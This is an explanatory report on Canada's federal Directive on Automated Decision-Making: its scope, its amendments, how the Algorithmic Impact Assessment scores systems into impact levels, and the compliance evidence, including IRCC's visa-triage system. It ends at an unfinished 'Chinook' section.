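# The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making

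## The Secretariat, the origins of the directive and the systems it covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat is the central agency that drafts the management rules for Canada's federal departments. Since 2019 those rules have included the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs software that makes decisions about people and businesses or helps officials make them. These decisions might concern a visitor's entry to Canada, a benefit claim, a public service job or a company's request to sell a new drug. Before using such software, a department must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and the score determines how much expert review, explanation and human involvement the department must provide.

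### Who makes the rules, and why departments must follow them

The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee that can issue binding management rules to departments. Its staff, the Secretariat, write the rules, advise departments on them and monitor compliance. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO), led by the Chief Information Officer of Canada, is responsible for digital and AI policy. Catherine Luelo, who held that post in 2023 with the rank of deputy minister, announced that year's amendments to the directive in a message to departments.

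Parliament never voted on the directive. It rests on the Treasury Board's authority over departments and in practice works as an internal instruction. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns the duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that uses the system, or to someone else whom the department's top civil servant names. If that person fails to comply, the Treasury Board can take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and that it thinks appropriate, which gives ministers wide discretion over their own departments. The section on consequences creates no offence and offers no compensation to people harmed by a non-compliant system. They must challenge the decision itself through any existing appeal or review, and the department has a duty to provide those options.

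The arrangement also has the advantage that the Treasury Board can amend a directive without taking a bill through Parliament, and it has done so several times.

Much of the directive is based on procedural fairness, the legal principle that a person should know what is at issue, have a chance to respond and get an unbiased hearing before a public body makes a decision that affects them. The more the decision matters to that person, the stronger the procedural protections the law requires.

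### From a public draft to a binding rule

According to the preamble to the directive, departments increasingly wanted to use AI to make or support administrative decisions, which under administrative law should be transparent, accountable, lawful and fair. Meeting these standards can be harder with AI, because an officer can be asked why she refused a permit, while a statistical model may not provide reasons that the applicant or a court could use.

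In 2018, officials drafted a white paper on responsible AI in public and released a first draft of the directive, which remains on the Secretariat's wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* as "Draft 1.0". While the directive was still a proposal, they also put an early questionnaire online, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. It has around 57 questions, and anyone could use it to score a hypothetical system before the rules applied to any department.

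Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board and Minister of Digital Government, launched the finished directive on 4 March 2019, during a day of talks between public servants and industry. In its news release, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), the Secretariat said that academics, companies and other governments had contributed to the work, and it called the openness of the process unprecedented in government. The Secretariat was praising its own work, but the public drafts support some of the claim. Canada had also led the writing of AI principles that the D9, a group of digitally advanced countries, adopted in November 2018.

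The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply. The later date also became the cut-off for coverage, so the directive does not apply to software from before April 2020 until someone changes it significantly.

### Which systems the directive covers

A system falls under the directive only if it meets five conditions. The June 2025 edition of the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples for each.

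The directive applies only to systems used by a department as defined in the Financial Administration Act, whose schedules cover approximately 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada Hub are exempt because of their founding statutes. The Canadian Armed Forces do not meet the Act's definition of a department, but National Defence does and must comply. The revenue agency's exemption is the one most Canadians are likely to encounter, since the agency assesses their taxes. Under the 2023 text, an agency or Crown corporation outside the directive could sign an agreement with the Secretariat to adopt the directive's requirements.

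For the directive to apply, the department must also have developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, or have significantly modified an older one. Significant modifications include upgrading what a system can analyze, applying it to a new population and lending it to another department for a different service. Security patches and moves to cloud hosting do not count, nor does retraining a model if its analytical capabilities stay much the same. The exception for retraining deserves some suspicion, because new training data can change who gets flagged even when the model's capabilities appear unchanged.

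The system must also play a part in an administrative decision. The directive defines this as a decision by an authorized official, under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown, that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Those affected may be Canadians, foreigners applying from abroad, federal employees or businesses. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct counts as an administrative decision. A score, recommendation or summary that an officer reads along the way is enough to bring the software under this part of the directive, even if a human makes the final decision.

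The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. Judgment is the hardest condition to apply. A neural network can meet it, and so can a short list of if/then rules if officials drew those rules from their own experience and discretion. The definition excludes software that only does arithmetic or applies a plain criterion from a law or regulation.

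Lastly, the system must be in production, which means that its output affects real clients. The directive exempts laboratory experiments on sample data, but it covers a small pilot if the results are used in decisions about actual people.

The directive applies when a department uses an AI tool to screen résumés and pass the strongest candidates on to an interview, even though a panel makes the final choice. Appointing someone to the public service is an administrative decision, and the tool does some of the sorting that a manager would otherwise do. The directive does not apply to software that turns away a 17-year-old from a program that a regulation limits to people aged 18 or over, because the regulation leaves no judgment to make.

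In other pairs of examples in the guide, the two systems are more alike. Software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-generated criteria is covered, but software that sorts them by age and province of residence under rules in legislation is not. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers is covered, but one that directs the public to a government web page is not. Coverage depends mainly on the decision, not the technology, so a simple scoring rule in a benefits office can be subject to all of the directive's duties, while a large language model that summarizes unclassified news for staff is subject to none.

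This design excludes much of the government's AI use from the directive. The directive doesn't cover research, program evaluation, brainstorming or drafting, even when the document being drafted is a policy that will later affect millions of people. The Secretariat suggests that departments comply voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions. Other federal rules on privacy and security still apply, but the main safeguard, a published assessment, becomes optional.

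Departments also apply the test to their own systems, with advice from their own lawyers on what counts as an administrative decision. A manager with a deadline has some reason to describe a tool as clerical, and the five conditions do not require anyone outside the department to confirm that description before the tool goes live. A department that accepts it is covered but cannot meet some requirement can ask for an exception from the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, which reviews major technology plans.

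The Policy on Service and Digital, the directive's parent policy, excludes national security systems from its scope. In the guide, the Secretariat still asks departments that use these systems in administrative decisions to meet every requirement they can without injuring national security. For example, a department could withhold sensitive details and still publish an AIA, a form the Secretariat designed to avoid releasing such information. For now, the Secretariat only encourages departments to comply, and it describes its direction on these systems as evolving.

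### The first three reviews

The 2021 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a review every six months, but officials did not keep to that schedule. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a slide deck for consultations, describes the earlier reviews. The first, in 2020–21, clarified requirements, updated references to other policies and strengthened some of the provisions on transparency and quality. The second, in 2021–22, led to guidelines on how to interpret the text.

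The third changed who was protected. The directive had dealt with services to the public, but the amendments of 25 April 2023 extended it to the government's internal services, such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. This is why the résumé tool in the example above is in scope. In her message to departments, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Luelo also announced that departments now had to publish the AIA, and the findings of any peer review by outside experts, before launching a system. This gives critics a chance to object before the system affects the public, if they are watching.

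The 2023 amendments added questions about why a department wanted automation and how the system might affect people with disabilities. They strengthened the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanation. They also extended the review period to two years and let the Chief Information Officer call for an earlier review. Departments had until 25 October 2023 to meet the new measures for new systems and until 25 April 2024 for existing ones.

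### The fourth review and the 2025 amendments

Work on the fourth review began in summer 2024. The Secretariat ran a survey from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025, according to its *Consultations on the 4th Review* page. It set out its proposed changes in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which shows them beside the 2023 wording. The version the Treasury Board adopted in 2025 differs from the proposal in places, and the Secretariat's later guidance gives firmer evidence on some points than on others.

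One proposal was to end the exclusion of the Agents of Parliament, the independent watchdogs that include the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The 2023 text exempted seven such offices. The Secretariat wanted to include them so that the directive would protect more people, and it appears to have succeeded. The 2024 edition of its scope guide listed the agents among the excluded institutions. That sentence is missing from the June 2025 edition, though the ones around it remain.

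The redraft also gave more attention to human rights. It would have required departments to test data and models for anything that might infringe human rights and freedoms, and then to check results against human rights obligations once the system was running. Whatever the exact wording of the duty in the directive, matching questions went into the questionnaire. In the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department has to state whether it has tested the system on people with a variety of disabilities and whether it has looked for proxies, meaning variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postal code can for ethnicity. As of May 2026, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists protected characteristics and performance across different groups of clients among the matters the questionnaire assesses.

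The Secretariat also proposed that departments record client complaints, unexpected effects and every human override of the system, and use those records to correct faults. This may be the most practical idea in the review. Overrides in a third of cases would show that something is wrong with the tool, while a complete absence of them could mean that the human check is a formality. The proposal was probably adopted, though the evidence is indirect and comes from the directive's numbering. The duty to carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for assessing how a measure affects different groups, was subsection 6.3.6 in the 2023 text. The proposed redraft moved it to 6.3.7 by inserting the record-keeping duty ahead of it, and on the May 2026 page it is 6.3.8. The adopted text therefore has two more subsections before that point than the 2023 text, and the record-keeping duty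 is probably one of them.

The directive may no longer require departments to release source code. The 2023 text required them to release custom code that the government owned, with exceptions for classified data and for material that access-to-information law would protect. The Secretariat proposed deleting this requirement, arguing that earlier general requirements had lapsed and no other federal code still had to be released. Subsection 6.2.6, which used to contain the requirement, now covers the government's access to proprietary systems, as it did in the redraft. This is consistent with deletion, but the requirement could have been moved elsewhere. If it is gone, outsiders have lost their only chance to inspect a system directly and must rely on what the department chooses to write in its AIA and on summaries of peer reviews.

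The proposed new definition of AI does not affect which systems the directive covers, because the directive applies to any technology that assists or replaces judgment. The 2023 text described AI as technology for tasks that would ordinarily require "biological brainpower". The Secretariat suggested dropping this description and putting the OECD's definition into the parent policy. The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It is unclear from the later guidance whether the policy now contains this definition.

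A list of unacceptable uses would have been a bigger step. Everything else in the directive is a condition on use, and a department that meets the conditions may proceed. The Secretariat's slides instead gave examples of things that no department should do, among them:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that limit their ability to function in society
- inferring ethnicity from hair and eye colour
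- taking police action on the sole basis of an AI prediction that someone will commit a crime
- using live facial recognition to find people who face a regulatory fine

The list of banned uses was to go into the Directive on Service and Digital, with the Chief Information Officer responsible for defining what was unacceptable. It is unclear whether the list was ever adopted. Neither the June 2025 scope guide nor the May 2026 AIA page mentions any banned use. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital* (2025), an August 2025 notice covering both that policy and the Directive on Service and Digital, concerns organizations that provide internal services to the rest of government.

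AIGS Canada, an outside group that works on AI governance and safety, wanted the review to go further. In its submission, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it asked for mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and whoever wants to run the system must make it. The group also called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and scenario planning, and took nuclear power and aviation as its models. Under the AIA, by contrast, a department can complete the questionnaire truthfully, receive a high score and still go ahead once it has met the duties for that level. Safety cases appear neither in the Secretariat's redraft nor in its May 2026 description of what departments must do. That description does include monitoring, but on a schedule that the department sets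 for itself.

The amended directive gave departments until 24 June 2026 to bring systems from before 24 June 2025 into line, according to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a paper on how organizations can comply with Canada's various AI rules. The Secretariat reissued its scope guide on 24 June 2025, which supports the starting date, but the deadline comes only from Etemad. If that deadline is right, systems that departments built or bought under the 2021 and 2023 versions of the directive now have to meet the 2025 version.

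## How the Algorithmic Impact Assessment scores a system and what each level requires

The AIA score puts each system in one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Under the 2023 text of the directive, a Level II system can refuse an application without direct human involvement, but at Level III a human must make the final decision, so a few points on the questionnaire can determine whether a person decides an applicant's case.

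### Who completes the questionnaire, and when

Departments score their own systems. The form records who answered the questions and which assistant deputy minister is responsible for the program. In its May 2026 instructions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends that the assessment be completed by a team that understands the program's clients, business processes, data and software. The team must consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage, and privacy officials should review the assessment before publication.

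The team completes the questionnaire twice before launch. It does this first at the start of the design phase, and the result shows which duties the project has to plan for. Many of the questions at this stage are about what the department intends to do, such as test its data for bias or consult the clients the system will affect most. The team answers again just before launch, when the same questions, in the Secretariat's spring 2025 wording, are about what the department has done. The department publishes this second set of results in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data.

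After launch, the department reviews the assessment on a schedule it chooses, and again whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and for those that handle many cases. Only a new assessment can lower a system's level; carrying out the duties attached to that level does not.

The questionnaire is a web form that anyone can open. Version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes. It kept the answers on the user's computer, where the government could not see them. A team can therefore easily learn how the tool works early in a project, and can also change an answer to see how the level changes without leaving a record of the earlier draft.

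### The questions and their points

The current version has 65 risk questions, for a maximum raw impact score of 169, and 41 questions about safeguards, for a maximum mitigation score of 77. The table compares these maximums with those in the Secretariat's 2023 version.

| Area | Questions (2023) | Maximum points (2023) | Questions (current) | Maximum points (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 16 | 27 | 10 | 22 |
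| System | 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 10 | 44 | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | 51 | 126 | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 32 | 44 | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | 34 | 46 | 41 | 77 |

Most of the impact questions call for a judgment on a four-step scale. One covers how reversible the decision's effects are, from "reversible" to "irreversible". Others cover the effect on people's rights, health or economic interests, and the harm if the system wrongly includes or overlooks someone. The data questions are more factual and cover the security classification of the input data, who collected it, and whether the system has to analyze unstructured material such as audio or images.

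The weights are in the tool's source code. In the notes that accompany the code, the Government of Canada explains that each scored answer has a label ending in its number of points. In a made-up example, "Yes" has the label "item1-3" and adds three points, while "No" has the label "item2-0" and adds none. In the actual questionnaire, the decision area now has a single scored question, in which the team ticks every category that applies to the decision, such as social assistance, employment, or access and mobility (which includes immigration). The question has eight boxes and a published maximum of eight points, which suggests that each box is worth one point.

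Much of the form is free text, where the team describes the model, explains why it chose a rating or says how it dealt with a concern. These explanations probably add nothing to the score, because the weights attach to listed answers. Still, a journalist or a refused applicant is likely to learn more from them than from the rest of the form.

### From points to a level

Let R be the raw impact score, M the mitigation score and C the current score. The rule depends on whether M reaches 80% of its maximum, which is 61.6 points, or 62 in whole points:

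- if M is below 61.6, then C = R
- if M is 61.6 or more, then C = 0.85 × R

The score percentage is 100 × C / 169. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

Suppose a department builds a system that recommends whether to approve a benefit, and its raw score is 90. That is 53% of 169, so the system is at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 points and the same risk answers, the current score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II.

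The 15% deduction can lower a system's level only if its raw score is a little above a boundary. Raw scores from 43 to 49 can fall from Level II to Level I, those from 85 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and those from 127 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. No system can drop more than one level. A system with a raw score of 110 gets the same deduction but stays at Level III.

### How the versions differ

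The questionnaire has grown from around 57 questions in the early prototype to 106 in the current version. In between, one version had 81 questions, 48 on risk and 33 on mitigation, and the 2023 version had 85. *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), a review for the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, reports that the tool's designers had evaluated it repeatedly since 2019 and updated its criteria. By then its users included the federal employment and transportation agencies, the veterans' department and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

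The biggest change since 2023 is that the technology counts for more of the score. In the 2023 version, the system and algorithm areas together were worth 6 of 126 points, or about 5%, so using a secret algorithm that nobody could explain added little to a system's score. They are now worth 32 of 169 points, or 19%. The algorithm questions also cover whether the model keeps learning while in use and whether it takes protected characteristics into account. Consultation also counts for more, up from 2 of 46 mitigation points to 10 of 77.

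Because the maximums change, a raw score means little unless the reader knows which version produced it. The assessment of a workload model for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs, gave a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. These figures fit the 2023 version. On that scale, 30 of 126 is 24%, just inside Level I, and 29 of 46 is 63%, too low for the deduction. Three more raw points would have raised the model to 26% and Level II, which would have required a peer review. On the current scale, a raw score of 30 would be 18%, but the current version has more questions that can add points, so the model might not score 30 again.

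### The duties at each level

The 2023 text of the Secretariat's directive ties these duties to the level:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice on every service channel in use | The same notice, plus published documentation on how the system works, its training data and the results of any reviews | Same as Level III |
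| Explanation | General explanation published for common results | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action, plus a published general description | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | System may decide without direct human involvement | Same as Level I | Humans intervene at specific points and make the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and training courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
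| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top civil servant) | Treasury Board |

From Level II upward, the department must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus. At Levels III and IV it needs continuity plans in case the system becomes unavailable.

The individual explanation is probably the most useful of these duties to someone the government has refused. Under the 2023 text, it must cover the system's role in the decision, the data and criteria the system used, its output and the main factors behind the result, along with any relevant means of recourse. A Level I system needs only a general explanation on a website, even if it contributes to a refusal.

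Other duties apply whatever the score. Before launch, a department must publish the AIA, set up processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias, and check that the data is accurate and up to date. It must also consult its lawyers, assess security risks and plan how it will monitor results. Clients must be able to learn what recourse they have against a decision. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders review it. The department must also publish information on how well the system meets the program's objectives.

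The 2025 amendments may have changed some cells in the table, mainly at the lower levels. In its November 2024 redraft, the Secretariat still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV and kept the same two approvals. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II, that Level I clients also receive notice, and that staff at every level have some training. At Levels I and II, humans would have taken part in quality assurance and been able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would have had to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness, a stronger duty than making the final decision. It is unclear how much of this the Treasury Board adopted.

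The peer review row is better supported, because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which uses the amended directive's numbering, has the same minimum numbers of experts. The 2023 text also let a department publish its system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. That option is missing from both the redraft and the guide, so it is probably no longer available.

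### Weaknesses in the scoring

The 15% deduction gives departments a reason to build in safeguards early, and it is too small to make a very risky system score as harmless. But a department gets either the full deduction or none. In the benefit example above, one mitigation point removes the requirements for a human to make the final decision, for the deputy head's approval, and for staff training courses. That point could come from any mitigation question, including one unrelated to human oversight, such as whether the department will post the system's data online.

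Some of the safeguards that count toward the deduction are ones the directive already requires for every system. The mitigation questions cover whether clients have a recourse process, whether the department tests its data for bias and whether it monitors performance. A department can therefore get part of the way to the deduction by following the baseline rules. In theory, it can also qualify without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points and it needs only 62. This was easier in 2023, when consultation was worth 2 points and a department needed 37 of the remaining 44.

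The Secretariat could keep the incentive without an abrupt threshold by increasing the deduction gradually with the mitigation score. A simpler fix would be to base the requirement for a human decision on the raw score, so that good record-keeping could reduce the paperwork but not remove that requirement.

Adding all the points together creates a different weakness, because harmless answers about data and technology can dilute a severe effect on someone's life. The impact area is worth 52 points, so a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31% and land at Level II. No real system would be that lopsided, but even the maximum on both impact and data is 107 points, or 63%, which is still Level III, so a system needs high scores in almost every area to reach Level IV.

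This fits poorly with the 2023 directive, which describes the levels only by the decision's effects and describes those of Level IV decisions as often irreversible and perpetual. The Secretariat has since described the score more accurately. On its May 2026 page, it lists the context in which the system operates and the risk of its data as additional factors that determine the level. But the new description doesn't help a person facing an irreversible decision from a system that uses simple data.

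Missing knowledge can also lower the score, because the Secretariat tells teams to pick the option with the fewest points when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it can understate risk, because a team that has not looked into a danger gets the same score as one that has looked and found none. The spring 2025 wording reduces this problem for the questions on whether the training data represents the clients and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination. A team can answer "unsure" to these but must then explain why.

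This would matter less if someone outside the project always checked the answers. An early paper on the tool, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, lists evidence of due diligence and possible limits on liability among the merits of impact assessments. These merits give a department more reason to complete the form than to look hard for problems.

Peer review is the main check on the impact level. Under the guide, reviewers start by comparing the AIA with the evidence to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department addresses them. Their report must include a statement validating the level. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and work, and they can ask for the model, its documentation and the results of bias tests. The guide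 suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

The department chooses the reviewers, however, and may pay them. Under the guide, reviewers must disclose payment as a possible conflict of interest. The guide recommends but does not require experts from outside the department. Reviewers have no veto. The assistant deputy minister considers their report before launch, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The department can publish a summary instead of the full report, and the guide encourages but does not require it to publish its response.

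The larger gap is at Level I, which requires no peer review. A department that scores a system too low, by mistake or on purpose, can end up at the only level where no outside expert has to confirm the score. A second opinion would have been useful for the Employment Insurance model, which scored three points below the Level II threshold.

The Secretariat oversees compliance and can help departments with their answers, and departments should be ready to produce evidence on request. The 2025 amendments may have given the Secretariat more regular information about systems. Subsection 6.5.2, new in the 2024 redraft, would require a department to send the Secretariat a summary before launch of how the system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive's requirements. The 2023 text had no subsection 6.5.2, but the May 2026 page refers to one as a reporting requirement. If the adopted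 duty matches the draft, the Secretariat now receives a summary of every covered system before launch, including those at Level I, although the summary is still the department's own account.

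## What published assessments and the immigration cases show about compliance

### Who checks compliance

Departments do most of the checking themselves, under the assistant deputy minister in charge of each program, while the OCIO oversees the directive across government. The directive's 2023 text makes the Chief Information Officer of Canada responsible for issuing guidance, maintaining the AIA, and working with other governments and sectors on common approaches, but not for inspecting departments or their systems.

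In its 2024 slides, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed closer supervision to increase and verify compliance. The assistant deputy minister would approve the AIA before publication and sign the compliance summary that goes to the Secretariat before launch. The Chief Information Officer would monitor how departments applied the directive and recommend changes, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly summary of departments' reports. The yearly summary would be the most useful measure to outsiders, who would not otherwise see what departments had reported. It is unclear whether the adopted text requires a yearly summary or whether the Secretariat has published any.

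The assistant deputy minister and the department's own chief information officer must approve a request for an exception before it goes to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025), departments must also send the board any digital initiative involving emerging technologies, so some AI projects go there even if they need no exception. But the board's criteria come from a framework that covers business, information, applications, technology and security, and a project can meet the criteria in all five areas and still treat applicants unfairly. The board probably has no list of banned uses to apply, since the October 2025 text omits the proposed duty for the Chief Information Officer to define them.

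The directive's 2023 text refers to a general compliance framework for sanctions, with separate appendices on consequences for institutions and for individuals. It is unclear whether the Treasury Board has ever imposed any of these consequences for a breach of this directive. The ministers on the Board have little political reason to penalize a colleague's department in public.

### The published assessments

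Departments were slow to start publishing assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early article on the AIA, cited a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had come in, from the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board replied that institutions were responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022) reports more than 300 federal AI projects documented in 2019–20, though many would have fallen outside the directive.

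Departments had published 22 assessments by 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. They released at least two more in 2025, so the total is at least 24 unless they have withdrawn some.

IRCC appears often among the assessments on the Open Government Portal. It released assessments of tools for visitor records and privately sponsored refugees in 2022, for work permits under the International Experience Canada program in 2023, and for study permit extensions and passport facial recognition in 2025. Veterans Affairs Canada has published assessments for mental health benefits and disability benefits. The Public Health Agency of Canada's assessment, from October 2021, covers the part of the ArriveCAN travel app that recognized proof of vaccination. The Canada Border Services Agency added an assessment of its Remote Reporting smartphone application in 2024.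 The Secretariat has also assessed a system of its own, a pilot of the hiring tool Knockri, in an entry from 2024.

The portal's search results list each assessment's publisher and publication date but not its impact level, so anyone counting assessments by level has to open each file.

Evidence of missing assessments comes mainly from outside government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a register of automated government tools from the Starling Centre at Western University. Only 4% of the 303 tools in the register (about 12) had a publicly available government assessment. The figure shows how little the public can read about these tools, but it is weaker evidence of non-compliance, because departments need assessments only for tools the directive covers.

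### The AI Register

In November 2025 the government released its first AI Register, fulfilling a commitment in the federal AI strategy. The register lists 409 systems at 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. The OECD describes it as an early version with basic features, which officials assembled from existing sources such as AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. A system that doesn't appear in those sources could easily be missing from the register.

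Not all 409 registered systems need a published assessment, so subtracting the two dozen or so assessments from 409 does not give the number of violations. About 44% of the registered systems are in development, and a department does not have to publish an assessment until just before launch. Some systems may predate April 2020. Others translate documents, write code or search legal databases, and support no administrative decision. The register also includes systems at the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt from the directive. However, the directive covers simple rule-based software that may not count as AI, so a department could need an assessment for a system that is not in the register.

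A rough calculation suggests that the number of missing assessments is more likely to be in the tens than in the hundreds. According to Das and colleagues, 21.4% of the registered systems use personal information and 39% are in production. If systems that use personal information are as likely to be in production as the others, about 34 systems fall into both groups. This estimate is loose because some of those systems need no assessment, while some outside the group do, including tools that make decisions about businesses. Nearly a quarter of the entries also do not specify their data.

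The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 tool finds approximate matches across datasets and flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide lists fuzzy matching for an officer as an example of an activity that the directive covers. The tool could still be exempt because of its age or a national security exclusion, but its register entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret the matches. Employment and Social Development Canada has a tool that highlights essential details for officers who review employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. This resembles another of the guide's examples, a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility.

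Das and colleagues analyzed the entire register. They counted systems by status, users, developer and data, then coded the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms that covers the algorithm itself, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion left to staff. They found that 86% of the systems are for government employees, and that the descriptions focus on efficiency and technical capability. Few entries explain how departments train staff to interpret a system's output or notice its mistakes. They also found few completed AIAs in the register.

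The 86% figure describes who operates the software, not whom it affects. An officer can use an internal tool to decide a stranger's case. The study relies on what departments chose to write down, so it cannot show how well the systems work or what officers do with them. The coding also involved interpretation. The first author did the initial round, the others refined it in discussion, and the team did not calculate how consistently different people would have assigned the codes.

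### How IRCC sorts visitor visa applications

In September 2018, before the directive existed, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and International Human Rights Program published *Bots at the Gate*, by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill. The report warned against using immigration as a testing ground for automated decisions, since the people affected often have few ways to defend their rights. It called for a freeze on new systems until they complied with a binding government-wide standard, and for an independent body to oversee them. The directive set a standard the following year, but oversight stayed inside government.

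IRCC's system for overseas visitor visas is the best-documented test of that standard. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined its AIA and its peer review. As they describe it, an application goes through these steps:

1. The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity.
2. For some applications, it automatically finds that the person is eligible for a visa. It cannot find anyone ineligible or refuse an application.
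3. An officer screens the automatically approved applicants for admissibility, a separate test that covers matters such as security and criminal history. The officer can reopen the question of eligibility if something in the file raises doubts.
4. Officers assess eligibility themselves in the remaining cases. They make the final decision on every application, and only they can refuse one.

Officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis. This should make them less likely to defer to the software, although an officer who regularly receives difficult files may still guess why.

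IRCC's answers put the system at Level II, for moderate impact. For rights and freedoms, the department chose "little to no impact", citing the system's limited role and its inability to refuse anyone. This argument is sound but incomplete. A mistaken approval does the applicant no harm, and an officer can still catch it, but the system also decides who gets faster processing. If it sends applicants of one nationality to the slower tier more often than those of another, they can wait longer even though the system never refuses anyone.

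The assessment does little to show whether this happens. It refers to bias tests and a Gender-based Analysis Plus, but many of the supporting documents are not public. Das and colleagues found little in it about how nationality or wealth might affect the results. The assessment also gives few details about the model's features or how the tiers are defined. Some of this brevity comes from the questionnaire itself, since only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

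The peer review by the National Research Council, the federal research agency, describes the model as a decision tree, which reaches a result through branching questions that a person can follow. Refusals made up a relatively small share of the cases, which can lead a model to learn mostly about approvals, so the developers sampled the data to deal with this imbalance. The reviewers called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They also recommended experiments with more complex methods, including neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. IRCC kept the single tree because the alternatives would be harder to explain.

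IRCC chose well. A more complex model might have sorted files more accurately, but the department would have found it harder to justify the results to an applicant or a judge. Peer review also worked as the directive intends, since the experts made a recommendation and the department answered it.

However, the review dealt mainly with modelling, not with what officers did with the files afterwards. Quarterly retraining also means the model in use may soon differ from the one the experts examined. Because routine retraining does not count as a significant modification, IRCC has to rely on its own monitoring to catch any bias that new data introduces.

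### What applicants said on Reddit

Das and colleagues compared these documents with posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They collected 3,227 posts in September 2025, the oldest from June 2021, and used software to group them by topic. Only three of the 42 topics dealt specifically with visitor visas, and these contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. They read those posts closely and coded them by hand.

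Applicants were trying to work out what officers wanted. One user said a friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter said his assets and financial situation were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Others compared waiting times or asked whether a US visa would speed things up. A pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth worried that a second refusal would hurt their future chances.

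The researchers argue that IRCC's transparency works for auditors but not for applicants, who cannot tell how much money is enough or why a file is taking so long. They also argue that the AIA gives too little weight to the harm of delay. The pregnant woman's case supports this, because even if an officer reverses a refusal next year, the birth will already have happened.

The posts are much weaker evidence about the triage system. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms, and a slow or unexplained decision could result from a backlog, an officer's judgment or a vague letter template. People who post on Reddit are also not a representative sample of applicants, and the researchers do not treat them as one. Testing the system's effect would require IRCC to publish waiting times and refusal rates by tier and nationality, ideally from before and after it introduced the software.

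### Chinook

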